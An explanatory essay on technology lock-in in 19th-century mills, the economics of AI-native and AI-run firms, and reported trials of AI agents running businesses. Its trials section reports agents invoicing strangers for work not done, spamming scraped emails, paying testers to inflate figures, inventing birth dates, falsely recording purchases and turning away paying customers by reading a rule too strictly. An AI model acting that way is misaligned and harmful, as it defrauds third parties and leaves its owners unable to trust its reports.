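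Only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since a mill that changed its owner and name could look like one mill closing and another opening. Steam mills were larger than water mills on average but less likely to last. The researchers could find 21% of the water mills from 1850 again in 1860, but only 14% of the steam mills.

Differences between counties support the idea that existing waterworks slowed the adoption of steam. Hornbeck and colleagues used the flow and fall of each county's rivers to calculate how much power they could supply. In 1850, counties with one standard deviation less potential water power had 65% fewer water mills. Over the next ten years, the share of mills using steam grew by 6.8 percentage points more in these counties, and the total number of mills grew by about 22% more. This growth came mainly from new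 mills, while established mills closed at a higher rate than elsewhere.

Counties with rivers poorly suited to water power adopted steam power faster, partly because it was more useful there and partly because fewer owners had a working water wheel to give up. In a simulation, such a county reached the average county's eventual level of steam use 38 years sooner.

### How new mills became locked in

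Nearly all the water mills of 1850 were gone by 1880, so they could not have delayed the spread of steam power for long by themselves. But many of the mills that replaced them also used water. Hornbeck and colleagues call this "recurring lock-in", because some firms in each new generation choose the old technology and then find it costly to switch.

Small mills chose water because steam had high fixed costs, which stay the same however much a mill produces. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam reduced the cost of producing each unit by 9% but had fixed operating costs about three times as high. At first, a steam engine also cost 2.4 times as much to buy as waterworks, though it eventually became cheaper.

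To see how a mill could become locked in, suppose its fixed costs are $300 a year with water and $750 with steam, which are round numbers close to these estimates.

1. A small mill opens and expects to spend $2,000 a year on materials and labour. Steam would save 9% of this, or $180, but would add $450 in fixed costs. The owner chooses water and pays for a dam and a wheel.
2. Ten years later the mill has grown and spends $6,000 a year. Steam would now save $540, which is $90 more than its extra fixed costs. Engines have also become cheaper and now cost the same as new waterworks, about $430. A new mill of this size would choose steam.
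3. The established mill would have to pay the full $430 for an engine, and it could not sell its old waterworks. At $90 a year, the engine would take almost five years to pay for itself. About four in five mills close within ten years, so the owner may reasonably decide to keep the water wheel.
4. Meanwhile another small mill opens nearby, and its owner chooses water for the same reason as the first.

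Mill owners could choose water power without being ignorant or short-sighted. In Hornbeck and colleagues' model, owners know that steam will become cheaper and that switching later may be costly, and some still choose water. In 1850, a third of the mills that would have used steam if they had been new were still using water. That share eventually fell to a sixth.

Hornbeck and colleagues used a larger model to estimate how much lock-in delayed steam. In the model, mills open, choose a power source, compete, grow or shrink, and close. They set 15 unknown quantities so that the model matched 15 features of the data, then simulated 1830 to 1900. They estimated that switching from water to steam cost only about two months' revenue, and that 93% of this cost was money already sunk in waterworks. The 93% figure depends on their assumption that the waterworks had no resale value.

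In simulations, 30% of mills would have used steam by 1854 if switching to it had been free, but not until 1877 if switching had been impossible. Actual use was roughly halfway between the two simulations, though closer to the slower one in the early years. A fairly small switching cost therefore seems to have delayed steam by about a decade, despite the very high turnover of mills.

The delay also harmed the wider economy, according to the model, because steam became more productive as more mills in a county used it. Local knowledge of how to run and repair engines probably grew, but a mill owner had no reason to consider this benefit to others. In the simulation, spending 1% of the mills' output in 1850 on buying up old waterworks produced a net gain worth about 11% of their annual output. Most of the gain came from new mills that the policy encouraged to open. The same policy would lose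 money if steam did not become more productive as neighbours adopted it, so the case for intervening is weaker than the evidence of lock-in.

### When entry spreads a technology quickly

A high rate of entry spreads a technology quickly only if many of the new firms adopt it. Suppose new firms replace 80% of all firms every ten years, 30% of the new firms use the technology, and no firm switches later. After ten years, 24% of all firms use it, and the share can never exceed 30%. If every new firm used it, the share would reach 80% in ten years.

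Hornbeck and colleagues used their model to test how fixed costs affect the speed of diffusion. They compared two imaginary technologies, each of which half of all firms would eventually use. One, like steam, had high fixed costs and a low cost per unit. The other was cheap to install but had a higher cost per unit. They kept the switching costs of the water mills in every case and measured how long each technology took to reach 47% of firms, since the last few points before 50% can take a very long time.

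| Old technology | New technology | Time for 47% of firms to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Low fixed costs, high cost per unit | High fixed costs, low cost per unit | 16 years |
| Low fixed costs, high cost per unit | Identical to the old technology | 3 years |
| High fixed costs, low cost per unit | Low fixed costs, high cost per unit | Within the first year |

The technology that is cheap to install spreads fast because small new firms choose it immediately. Those that succeed keep using it as they grow, so few of them become locked into the old technology. Use of the new technology rises above 50% for a while. Prices are high at first, so very small firms can make a profit until competition drives them out.

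High fixed costs and switching costs cause a long delay only when they occur together. In the model, if firms could switch for free, both technologies would reach their long-run shares immediately. If the new technology is cheap to install, switching costs matter little because small firms can start with it.

The one-year figure is not a forecast for any real technology. In the simulation, the technology arrives fully developed, new firms know how to use it, and nothing limits how many can open at once. The simulation also uses the rapid turnover of 19th-century mills, and new firms would spread a technology more slowly in an industry where firms last longer. It counts firms rather than their output. If most firms using the new technology are small, they could make up half of all firms while producing much less than half of what the industry sells.

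### How well AI fits the condition

Hornbeck and colleagues give large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as an example of an innovation that small firms can use without a large fixed investment. The developer pays to train the model, and customers pay a subscription or pay for what they use, so a two-person company can use much the same model as a bank. AI may even spread more easily than the low-fixed-cost technology in the simulation, which had a higher cost per unit. If AI does a task more cheaply than a person at any scale, a new firm has little financial reason to choose the old method.

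Access to a model is only part of the cost of building a firm around it. The firm must also connect the model to its records, write procedures, test the results and decide who will deal with mistakes. Much of this work costs the same however many customers the firm has.

Suppose a new accountancy practice must spend $200,000 on an AI system that saves $100 on each tax return. It would recover the money after 2,000 returns. A practice that expected only 300 returns a year might hire another accountant instead, just as a small mill chose water power. If a software company sold a ready-made system for $5,000, the practice would recover its cost after 50 returns and would probably choose AI from the start.

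Ready-made systems would therefore make it much easier for small firms to enter with AI, although established practices could buy the same systems.

AI that controls machinery has higher fixed costs and is more like steam power. London Business School's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* reports that robot adoption can differ sixfold between firms in the same American manufacturing industry. In online grocery, highly automated warehouses operate alongside smaller ones that rely mainly on people. A new grocer with few orders may still have good reason to open one of the smaller ones, so new firms alone would spread robots slowly.

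Cotton spinning is a better guide than steam where AI requires a new way of organising work. The founders of an AI-native firm may not know how many people it needs, which decisions to check or how to charge customers. Later entrants can copy the designs that worked. AI-native firms could learn faster than French cotton mills did, because software is usually easier to change than a building. But some mistakes, such as errors in a company's accounts, may go unnoticed for months or years.

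AI-native firms could become locked in to their original methods too. Suppose a company founded in 2026 uses AI to prepare its work and employs 20 people to check it. If AI later becomes reliable enough to work without them, a new competitor could open with two people. The older company might still have a long office lease, redundancy payments to make, and contracts that promise human review. These costs need not be large to delay change, since switching cost the mills only about two months' revenue.

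Each time AI improves in a way that calls for a different kind of firm, another generation of new firms could face this problem. Those that can change their staffing and contracts cheaply would adapt, while the rest would become the established firms that the next entrants replace.

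## What it would take for AI to do the work of a whole firm

In an AI-run firm, AI has to do nearly everything that an ordinary company's staff do, including much that nobody would list as a task, while an AI-native firm can leave the hardest parts of its work to people. Automating only most of a company's tasks is easier, but the gain in speed is much smaller.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose an accountancy practice spends 100 hours on a client's annual accounts, and AI makes 80 hours of that work 20 times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 4, but the other 20 remain, so the job takes 24 hours, which is about four times faster than before. If AI made all of the work 20 times faster, the job would take 5 hours.

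The rule behind this is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. With p = 0.8, the whole job can become at most 5 times faster, even if AI does its part instantly, because people still need 20 hours for their part. Giving AI more of the job therefore helps more than making the AI faster. With k still at 20, raising p to 0.95 brings the job down to just under 10 hours.

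Amodei applied this reasoning to jobs at a press briefing in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is the limit when 90% of the work is automated (p = 0.9). But people will only stay fully employed if customers want roughly ten times as much of what they make. Amodei added that companies could instead produce the same amount with fewer people.

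A new accountancy practice can be much cheaper than its rivals without automating the last 20 hours, but those hours limit how fast it can grow. Suppose an established practice employs 1,000 accountants. A new practice whose accountants do only those 20 hours would need 200 accountants to serve the same clients. If it started with 20 and increased its staff by 50% a year, it would reach 200 in just under six years. With the old methods it would need 1,000, which would take almost ten years. An AI-run practice would not have to hire accountants, but it would still have to win the clients.

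### Weak links

Economists apply a similar idea to whole industries in what they call weak-link models. In these models every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

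Here s is the share of costs spent on the automated tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When σ is below 1, infinite output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), the same as the upper limit in Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3.

The first two rows below are their examples, and the other three apply the same formula to larger shares.

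| Tasks that machines do with infinite productivity | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the US economy | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| All cognitive work, taken as a third of the economy | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 80% of costs | 2.0 | 5 |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 | 100 |

These figures leave out any gain from moving freed workers to the remaining tasks, so they are too low for a firm whose staff can switch tasks. The last few tasks still matter a great deal, because at σ = 0.5, going from 95% to 99% automation multiplies output by five, as much as automating the first 80% does.

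Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. They suggest that people may keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal.

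The simulations depend on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. They estimate that in private business as a whole, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The general point about weak links does not depend on these numbers. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

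*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. But weak links limit a whole economy more than a single firm, because a firm can buy what it cannot automate. An online shop run by AI can pay a courier to deliver its parcels without needing delivery robots, though it then depends on the courier's prices and speed.

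### What a firm does besides its tasks

A company would not run itself even if AI could do every task in its job descriptions. Somebody also has to:

- Decide what to sell, at what price, and when to drop a product that is failing.
- Find customers. The consultancy BCG, in a 2025 article on companies without employees, breaks down the work of a salesperson who approaches new clients. It involves identifying likely buyers, ranking them, choosing when and how to contact each one, and knowing when to give up.
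- Coordinate the work. AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) would have to pass information between departments, settle disagreements and decide how many agents each job needs.
- Keep records and knowledge. These include contracts and client histories, but also things that nobody has written down, such as why the company stopped using a certain supplier.
- Bear responsibility. Somebody has to sign contracts, pay for mistakes and answer to a court.

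Better AI could take over most of the first four. Responsibility is different because it depends on law. BCG notes that no country recognises an AI system as a legal person, so it expects human founders to sign documents and take on the company's legal duties. One person could do this even for a very large firm, but they would be liable for decisions they had not made.

The economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy and sell each piece of work separately. His answer was transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to do a job, agreeing terms and checking the result. Patel explains in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that without companies, an employer would have to rehire everyone and rent a new office each morning. In Coase's theory, companies grow larger when organising work inside them becomes cheaper.

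AI could reduce both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from outside. Suppose a company's bookkeeping costs $50,000 a year in wages and $20,000 in managers' time. The company could instead pay an outside firm $45,000 and spend $30,000 on choosing that firm and checking its work. Keeping the work in-house is cheaper, at $70,000 against $75,000. If AI halves the cost of choosing and checking, outsourcing costs $60,000 and the company would save money by closing its bookkeeping department. But if AI also cuts the cost of managers' time to $4,000, the in-house total falls to $54,000 and keeping the department is cheaper.

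Patel expects the cost of organising work inside firms to fall so far that firms become much larger. Large established companies have the most to gain from this, since they suffer most from meetings and internal disputes, so it would not necessarily favour new firms. If the cost of buying from outside falls faster than the cost of organising work inside, new firms have the advantage. A founder could start with the one part of a business that AI does well and buy everything else, from legal advice to warehousing.

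### Copying workers, knowledge and whole firms

Patel's essay describes how a company might operate if all its workers and managers were AI systems that could do basically anything a human can. He developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel was only "25% sure" that it roughly described how such firms would work.

Companies today take a long time to find and train good people. If an AI could match Google's best engineers, Google could run a million copies of it, each with the same judgement and experience, and would only have to pay for the training once. If training an AI tax specialist cost $10 million, for example, running 10,000 copies would bring the training cost down to $1,000 per copy. A company could also copy a whole team of AIs that worked well together.

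The head of Google cannot personally oversee some 200,000 employees, but Patel imagines copies of an AI chief executive replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. These copies could plan every product, review every code change and answer every customer. Since they would share the same aims, the company would no longer have to worry about staff putting their own interests first.

Copying an AI system costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes computing power. Patel therefore expects firms to spend the most on computing for their most valuable decisions. He suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, which could, for example, simulate how regulators and competitors would respond to a takeover.

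The copies would also pool what they learned. If a human accountant finds a better way to handle an unusual tax return, a few colleagues may hear about it. In Patel's firm, a central AI system would gather such discoveries from every copy and pass them on to all the others. A firm with more customers would learn faster, but Patel later argued that returns would diminish, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn much more on the job than the next thousand. The first successful firm might therefore not gain an unbeatable lead.

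An AI-run firm would consist largely of software, so its owner could copy the whole organisation and put it to work in another city or a similar trade. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies are made of people, who are not "interchangeable, easily copied widgets".

Copying AI-run firms could remove one of the main delays in earlier cases of replacement. In French cotton spinning, it took more than 30 years for firms to work out how to organise a mill and for the better mills to displace the rest. If one AI-run accountancy practice found an arrangement that worked, its owner could open a hundred more like it. But the copies would have the same faults, so an error in the original's tax calculations would reach the clients of all hundred at once.

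Patel's argument is more about how fast an AI-run firm could grow than about whether it would be a new firm. His main example is Google, an established company. He also argues that once any firm can copy skilled workers, its main protection from competitors will be its data and intellectual property. General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers, but it cannot get the millions of hours of driving records that Tesla used to train its self-driving system. In industries where such records matter, new firms lack the data that established firms already have.

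Patel also does not think that one firm would inevitably take over the whole economy. A company can plan its own work efficiently, but it needs market profits and losses to judge whether its plans were good. A company that grew too large could lose track of what customers wanted.

Physical work may well be the last part of a firm's work that AI takes over. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the next few decades, has the first companies without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Automated management then spreads quickly, with human boards overseeing it and people working under it in jobs that suit them. Many firms stop employing people for physical work only in the late 2030s, when general-purpose robots become cheap. If this happened, AI could be making a company's decisions long before the company could grow without hiring.

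### An insurer with no employees

BCG's article opens with a thought experiment in which an insurance executive wakes up to the news that a new insurer has launched with no employees. It charges 50% less than its rivals, is open at all hours and settles claims in minutes. Within hours, the share price of the executive's company collapses.

BCG wrote that AI-only firms might arrive in five years or 15, if at all, and did not estimate how likely they were. It expected the first ones to appear in businesses that need little contact with the physical world, such as software development, algorithmic trading and digital marketing. The remaining technical obstacles it listed were reasoning, coordination between agents, memory and dealing with the outside world. It reported rapid progress in reasoning, with the longest task that a leading model could work on alone rising from just over an hour in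 May 2025 to more than 30 hours by September.

The article gives reasons why such a firm could compete. It would pay for computing instead of wages, and BCG estimated that the cost of using AI models was falling about tenfold each year. Some insurers built around AI already reported processing claims more than 50 times faster. The firm could also add or remove agents as demand changed, and revise its strategy weekly instead of yearly.

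Halving the price of insurance would be harder than the scenario suggests, because much of each premium pays for claims. Suppose an insurer spends $70 of every $100 in premiums on claims and $30 on staff and other expenses. If AI cut those expenses to nothing, the insurer could charge $70. To charge $50, it would also have to reduce the cost of claims by almost 30%, perhaps by detecting fraud or turning away risky customers. A business whose costs are mostly wages, such as an accountancy practice, could cut its prices much further.

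BCG advises established companies, and most of its article is about how they could respond. They could rebuild their main processes around AI or set up a separate new business. They could also sell AI-only firms something those firms lack, for example by guaranteeing that a new insurer will pay its claims. CaseFlood, one of BCG's examples of a startup that offers AI in place of a whole team, sells law firms AI agents that handle enquiries from possible clients. If products like this work, they help established firms rebuild around AI.

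### Whether slow uptake shows missing capability

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that AI had not spread further through the economy because it could not yet do enough. He rejected the explanation that companies were just slow to adopt it, calling this "cope", a comforting excuse. If AI systems were like human workers, he wrote, companies would take them on faster than they hire people. A new AI worker could read all of a company's files and messages within minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because ability is hard to judge in advance, whereas a company could run another copy of an AI system that had already worked well.

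Patel pointed to revenue as evidence. Office and professional workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work. He put AI developers' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of those wages. That estimate seems too low, since by the end of 2025 Anthropic alone was earning revenue at a rate of $9–10 billion a year, or about one three-thousandth of $30 trillion in wages. Even so, slow purchasing departments could hardly explain such a large gap on their own.

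Patel said that AI could not yet learn on the job as people do. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was judging from slides whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a system to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and a job includes many such small tasks, which change from day to day. A person can learn them from a few corrections, but it would not be worth training a separate system for each one. Patel thought that AI might need another five to ten years to learn as well as people do.

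Patel quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who compared AI to skilled and enterprising immigrants. In Byrnes's view, new technologies take decades to spread, but such immigrants find a place in an economy almost immediately, so AI that could do what they do should spread as fast. A version of this comparison appears in a reply to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, a 2024 essay in which Jason Crawford argued from the history of steam and electricity that the transition to AI would take decades. According to the reply, no existing AI could act like such an immigrant, and building one that could will probably take a new kind of learning algorithm.

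Byrnes's standard for human-like AI includes the ability to found and run companies. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he wrote that a language model of the time would "crash and burn" if asked to start a company and run it for years. An AI that met this standard would not need an employer to find a use for it.

Another reply to Crawford is that AI could itself do the work needed to adopt it. Suppose rebuilding a company's systems around AI takes 20,000 hours of skilled work. Ten engineers would need about a year, while a hundred equally skilled AI agents working around the clock would need less than nine days. If legal and security approvals take another three months either way, the whole project shrinks from 15 months to a little over three. By Amdahl's law, the approvals then limit how much faster the project can go, but a new firm with no existing systems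 or committees could skip many of them.

The comparison with immigrants has several weaknesses. Skilled immigrants usually join employers that already have customers, managers and a legal identity. Unlike AI systems, they can also sign contracts, open bank accounts and be held responsible for what they do. One person who replied to Crawford doubted that the typical immigrant integrates within months. Someone with an outstanding record might soon be running a desk at a large bank, but many others start with odd jobs. Very few people, immigrants or not, found a large company. The comparison is therefore better evidence that existing firms will hire AI quickly than that AI will quickly replace those firms.

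Some evidence suggests that skilled immigration leads to new companies. Noahpinion's *Roundup 86 unintended consequences* describes research by Kwon, Lee and Monras on a 2016 rule that let foreign science and engineering graduates work in the United States for longer. In places where the rule increased the number of skilled immigrants, more firms started up and demand for skilled American workers rose. The new firms thus seem to have needed local workers too. These immigrants had studied in the United States, so they had already had years to learn how the country worked.

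Patel's argument also doesn't distinguish weak capability from slow buyers, since both keep sales low. Large companies adopted the same Anthropic coding tool months later than startups did. But a buyer can switch quickly when the purchase is small and easy to judge. In another reply to Crawford, Branwen describes looking for artists to draw ornamental capital letters for a website, then ending the search the same night that image generators became good enough. Nobody else had to approve the decision, and a bad letter would have done no harm.

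Figures on how many people use AI at work may also understate its spread if new firms are using it to win customers. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) raises this possibility in response to Citadel Securities, a financial firm that expected slow adoption inside institutions to prevent an AI-driven growth explosion. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, and a new firm with ten employees uses AI to take 20% of the market. If the established firms shrink in proportion, they are left with 800 employees. About 1% of the industry's workers then use AI heavily, but they supply a fifth of its customers.

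New firms therefore test Patel's claim better than large companies do. An established company may be slow to use even very capable AI, but a founder can let it run the whole business from the first day. If AI could already run a firm without help, someone should be able to show it in a simple trade that needs no licence and few physical goods, and several companies have tried.

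## What AI-run businesses have achieved in trials

In the main public trials up to early December 2026, no AI system made a profit from a business it had founded, though some of the businesses won customers. AI did much better with a vending machine that people had set up for it. Causes of the losses included overpriced advertising, websites that block automated visitors, forgotten instructions and dishonest selling.

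### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by putting it in charge of real businesses, published its MMM-Bench trial on 5 December 2026. Three of the most capable public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, each founded five businesses. For each business, the model had to think of a product, build a website and find real customers.

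*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial of AI-run businesses that opened on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a payment service, email and a web browser. The models could not send sales messages to strangers. They had to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot.

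All 15 lost money. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

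Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising because it had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. A model that spent nothing would have ranked higher. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought Astra's conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data. Astra also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

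Each model ran only five businesses, which is too few to rank the models with any confidence. One business, which sold same-day funeral programmes, accounted for about half of Claude's total loss.

Claude's results better show how far AI is from running a profitable business. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,710, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. All the sales in the trial came through Google's advertising service. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's advertisements bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Claude would then have nearly broken even if the extra orders cost almost nothing to fulfil.

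A three-day-old shop with no reviews might not turn 4% of clicks into sales, whoever ran it. Claude's choice of products was a clearer weakness. Funeral programmes and energy reports for builders' permits earned $654 from six sales, but the other five sales brought in $44, or about $9 each. Even at a 4% rate, a sale takes 25 clicks, so a $9 product loses money if each click costs more than 36 cents.

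The losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Andon Labs concluded that AI could not yet run a profitable business on its own but was getting close.

### Finding customers

An AI agent at Listen Labs, a customer research company, attracted far more buyers. Listen Labs' *Our intern built the first zero-person business* describes how an intern told the agent to create a viral app using AI image generation, without giving it a product idea. The agent had two weeks and could use the company's own system for interviewing people.

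The agent first asked 200 people about everyday problems they would pay to solve, then tested 100 product ideas. Its first app scored people's looks from a photograph, and 78% of testers called the score actively harmful. The agent replaced the app with StyleFits, which suggests clothes, haircuts and colours. When people compared the price with what ChatGPT would do for free, the agent reduced it from $5 to $3 for eight reports and made the first report free.

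StyleFits attracted more than 400 paying users. It earned $1,293 but spent $2,000 on advertising, so each customer brought in about $3 and cost about $5 to attract. The full loss was larger, because the agent also used 2,000 interviews and a lot of computing. An outside company would have paid another $10,000 for the interviews, even at $5 each.

The agent still needed people to open an advertising account, which required a selfie and an identity document, and to enter the security keys for its payment and database services. Employees did these jobs when it asked. An owner could do most of them once, when the business opened, so they would slow the founding of an AI-run firm more than its later growth.

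An agent that cannot reach potential buyers has little chance to show whether it can sell. In July 2026 the research company Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol $350, a computer and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to expand the business as much as possible in 24 hours. The company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports that the app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

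GPT-5.6 Sol managed the app's code well but could not post on the websites where new apps usually get users, partly because those sites block automated visitors. Login errors also kept it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. One of its payment cards did not work because of a fault that Bottleneck Labs had not caught, and its computer ran out of memory and froze for three hours. The model emailed the founder of a patient support group, who agreed to post about the app for it. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

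Bottleneck Labs gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5, $300 each and 72 hours. Each had its own computer, bank account and payment service, and was told to "make as much money as you can, starting now". Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned no revenue except $5 that Grok paid itself.

The seven businesses had only 11 genuine visitors in total. Typically about 4% of visitors buy something, so 11 visitors would produce less than half a sale on average, and the trial provides hardly any evidence about the quality of what the models offered. The models could have bought more advertising but spent only $360 of their combined $2,100. Almost all of them also chose to pause for most of the 72 hours, and one, Muse, stopped for more than 40 hours in a row. Too little initiative therefore contributed to the poor results,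 as did the obstacles the models met on websites.

Running the seven models for three days cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the businesses spent on everything else. That is $400 per business, or about $4,000 a month at the same rate. Even with no wages to pay, a small AI-run firm would need substantial sales to cover computing at that price.

### Dishonest selling

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial could contact strangers, and sent 2,797 emails. Qwen offered to check the quality of publicly available software. When its email providers limited how many messages it could send, it began issuing invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to recipients automatically. It sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 to people who had not ordered anything, for work it had not done.

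Grok collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts on an internet forum and advertised a CV-rewriting service. One person complained of receiving about three messages a day. Grok also issued $81 of unrequested invoices, bringing the total to $12,431. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices. An ordinary owner might have been liable for those invoices.

GPT-5.6 Sol had been misleading in a different way in the first trial. It paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app to raise the number of users, and set up the test to reward them for buying a subscription. The business would have been paying its own customers to make its figures look better.

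These agents could write a sales message, set up a payment system and get around a blocked email account. They failed because they treated more users or invoices as success, whether or not anybody wanted the product. More skill alone would not fix this, and could let a dishonest agent reach more people before its owner noticed.

The models in MMM-Bench behaved better, though the ban on contacting strangers gave them less opportunity to misbehave. Gemini twice entered invented dates of birth on registration forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude refused to give a false date of birth. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and filed 21 requests for human help.

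Gemini needed the least help from people, partly because it made things up. As long as online services expect a human applicant, an honest agent will sometimes need a person's help. The number of tasks an agent completes alone is therefore a poor measure of how ready it is to run a company.

### A shop with human staff

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles, games and other goods. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. It told Luna to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model than those in MMM-Bench.

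Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff after telephone interviews. Some interviews lasted five to 15 minutes, and Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if the applicant asked. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that by August 2026 Luna had managed the shop for five months. The shop had made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs said it had never expected a profit.

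That month Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the case as an early glimpse of working for an AI, but people were closely involved in the decision. Luna had written an attendance policy and later lost track of it. *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that it had also told staff not to worry about being late. An Andon Labs staff member asked Luna to find the policy, told it about earlier warnings and asked it to consider whether the worker was right for the job. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs, the legal employer, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

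The case is better evidence of poor memory than of harsh management. An AI model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it must save notes and consult them at the right time. Luna had the policy but did not look it up. It also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

Other agents had similar trouble. Early in Listen Labs' research, people hinted that they would have to trust a product before paying for it. The agent ignored this when it built its first app, and acted on it only after several more studies led to the same conclusion. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. Handling dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of several orders and recorded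 items as bought when it had not bought them. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

These cases fit well with Patel's argument that AI could not yet learn on the job as people do. A human manager who had written an attendance policy would probably remember it when an employee kept arriving late.

Some mistakes were more about practical judgement. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When staff pointed this out, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon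 Behavioral Evaluation*, Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before Andon Labs replaced it with an OpenAI model.

The café employees therefore corrected the AI's mistakes as well as making coffee. At Andon Market, by contrast, the staff had too little authority to help. When two doctors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take payment. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

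AI has done best at the simplest kind of business, a small office shop. Project Vend, which began in 2025, put a Claude agent in charge of one in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money, and staff talked it into selling metal cubes below cost. Later versions with better models and tools had few loss-making weeks, though Anthropic still found them naive about contracts and impostors. Lukas Petersson, head of Andon Labs, which ran the project with Anthropic, said in June 2026 that he did not think people could run the office vending machine much better than the AI did. He acknowledged that shops and cafés were messier because they involved contractors, staff and city regulators.

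### Simulated businesses

AI makes far more money in a simulated vending business. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and manages one machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, restock the machine and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test as measuring whether an agent can stay coherent and profitable over a very long period.

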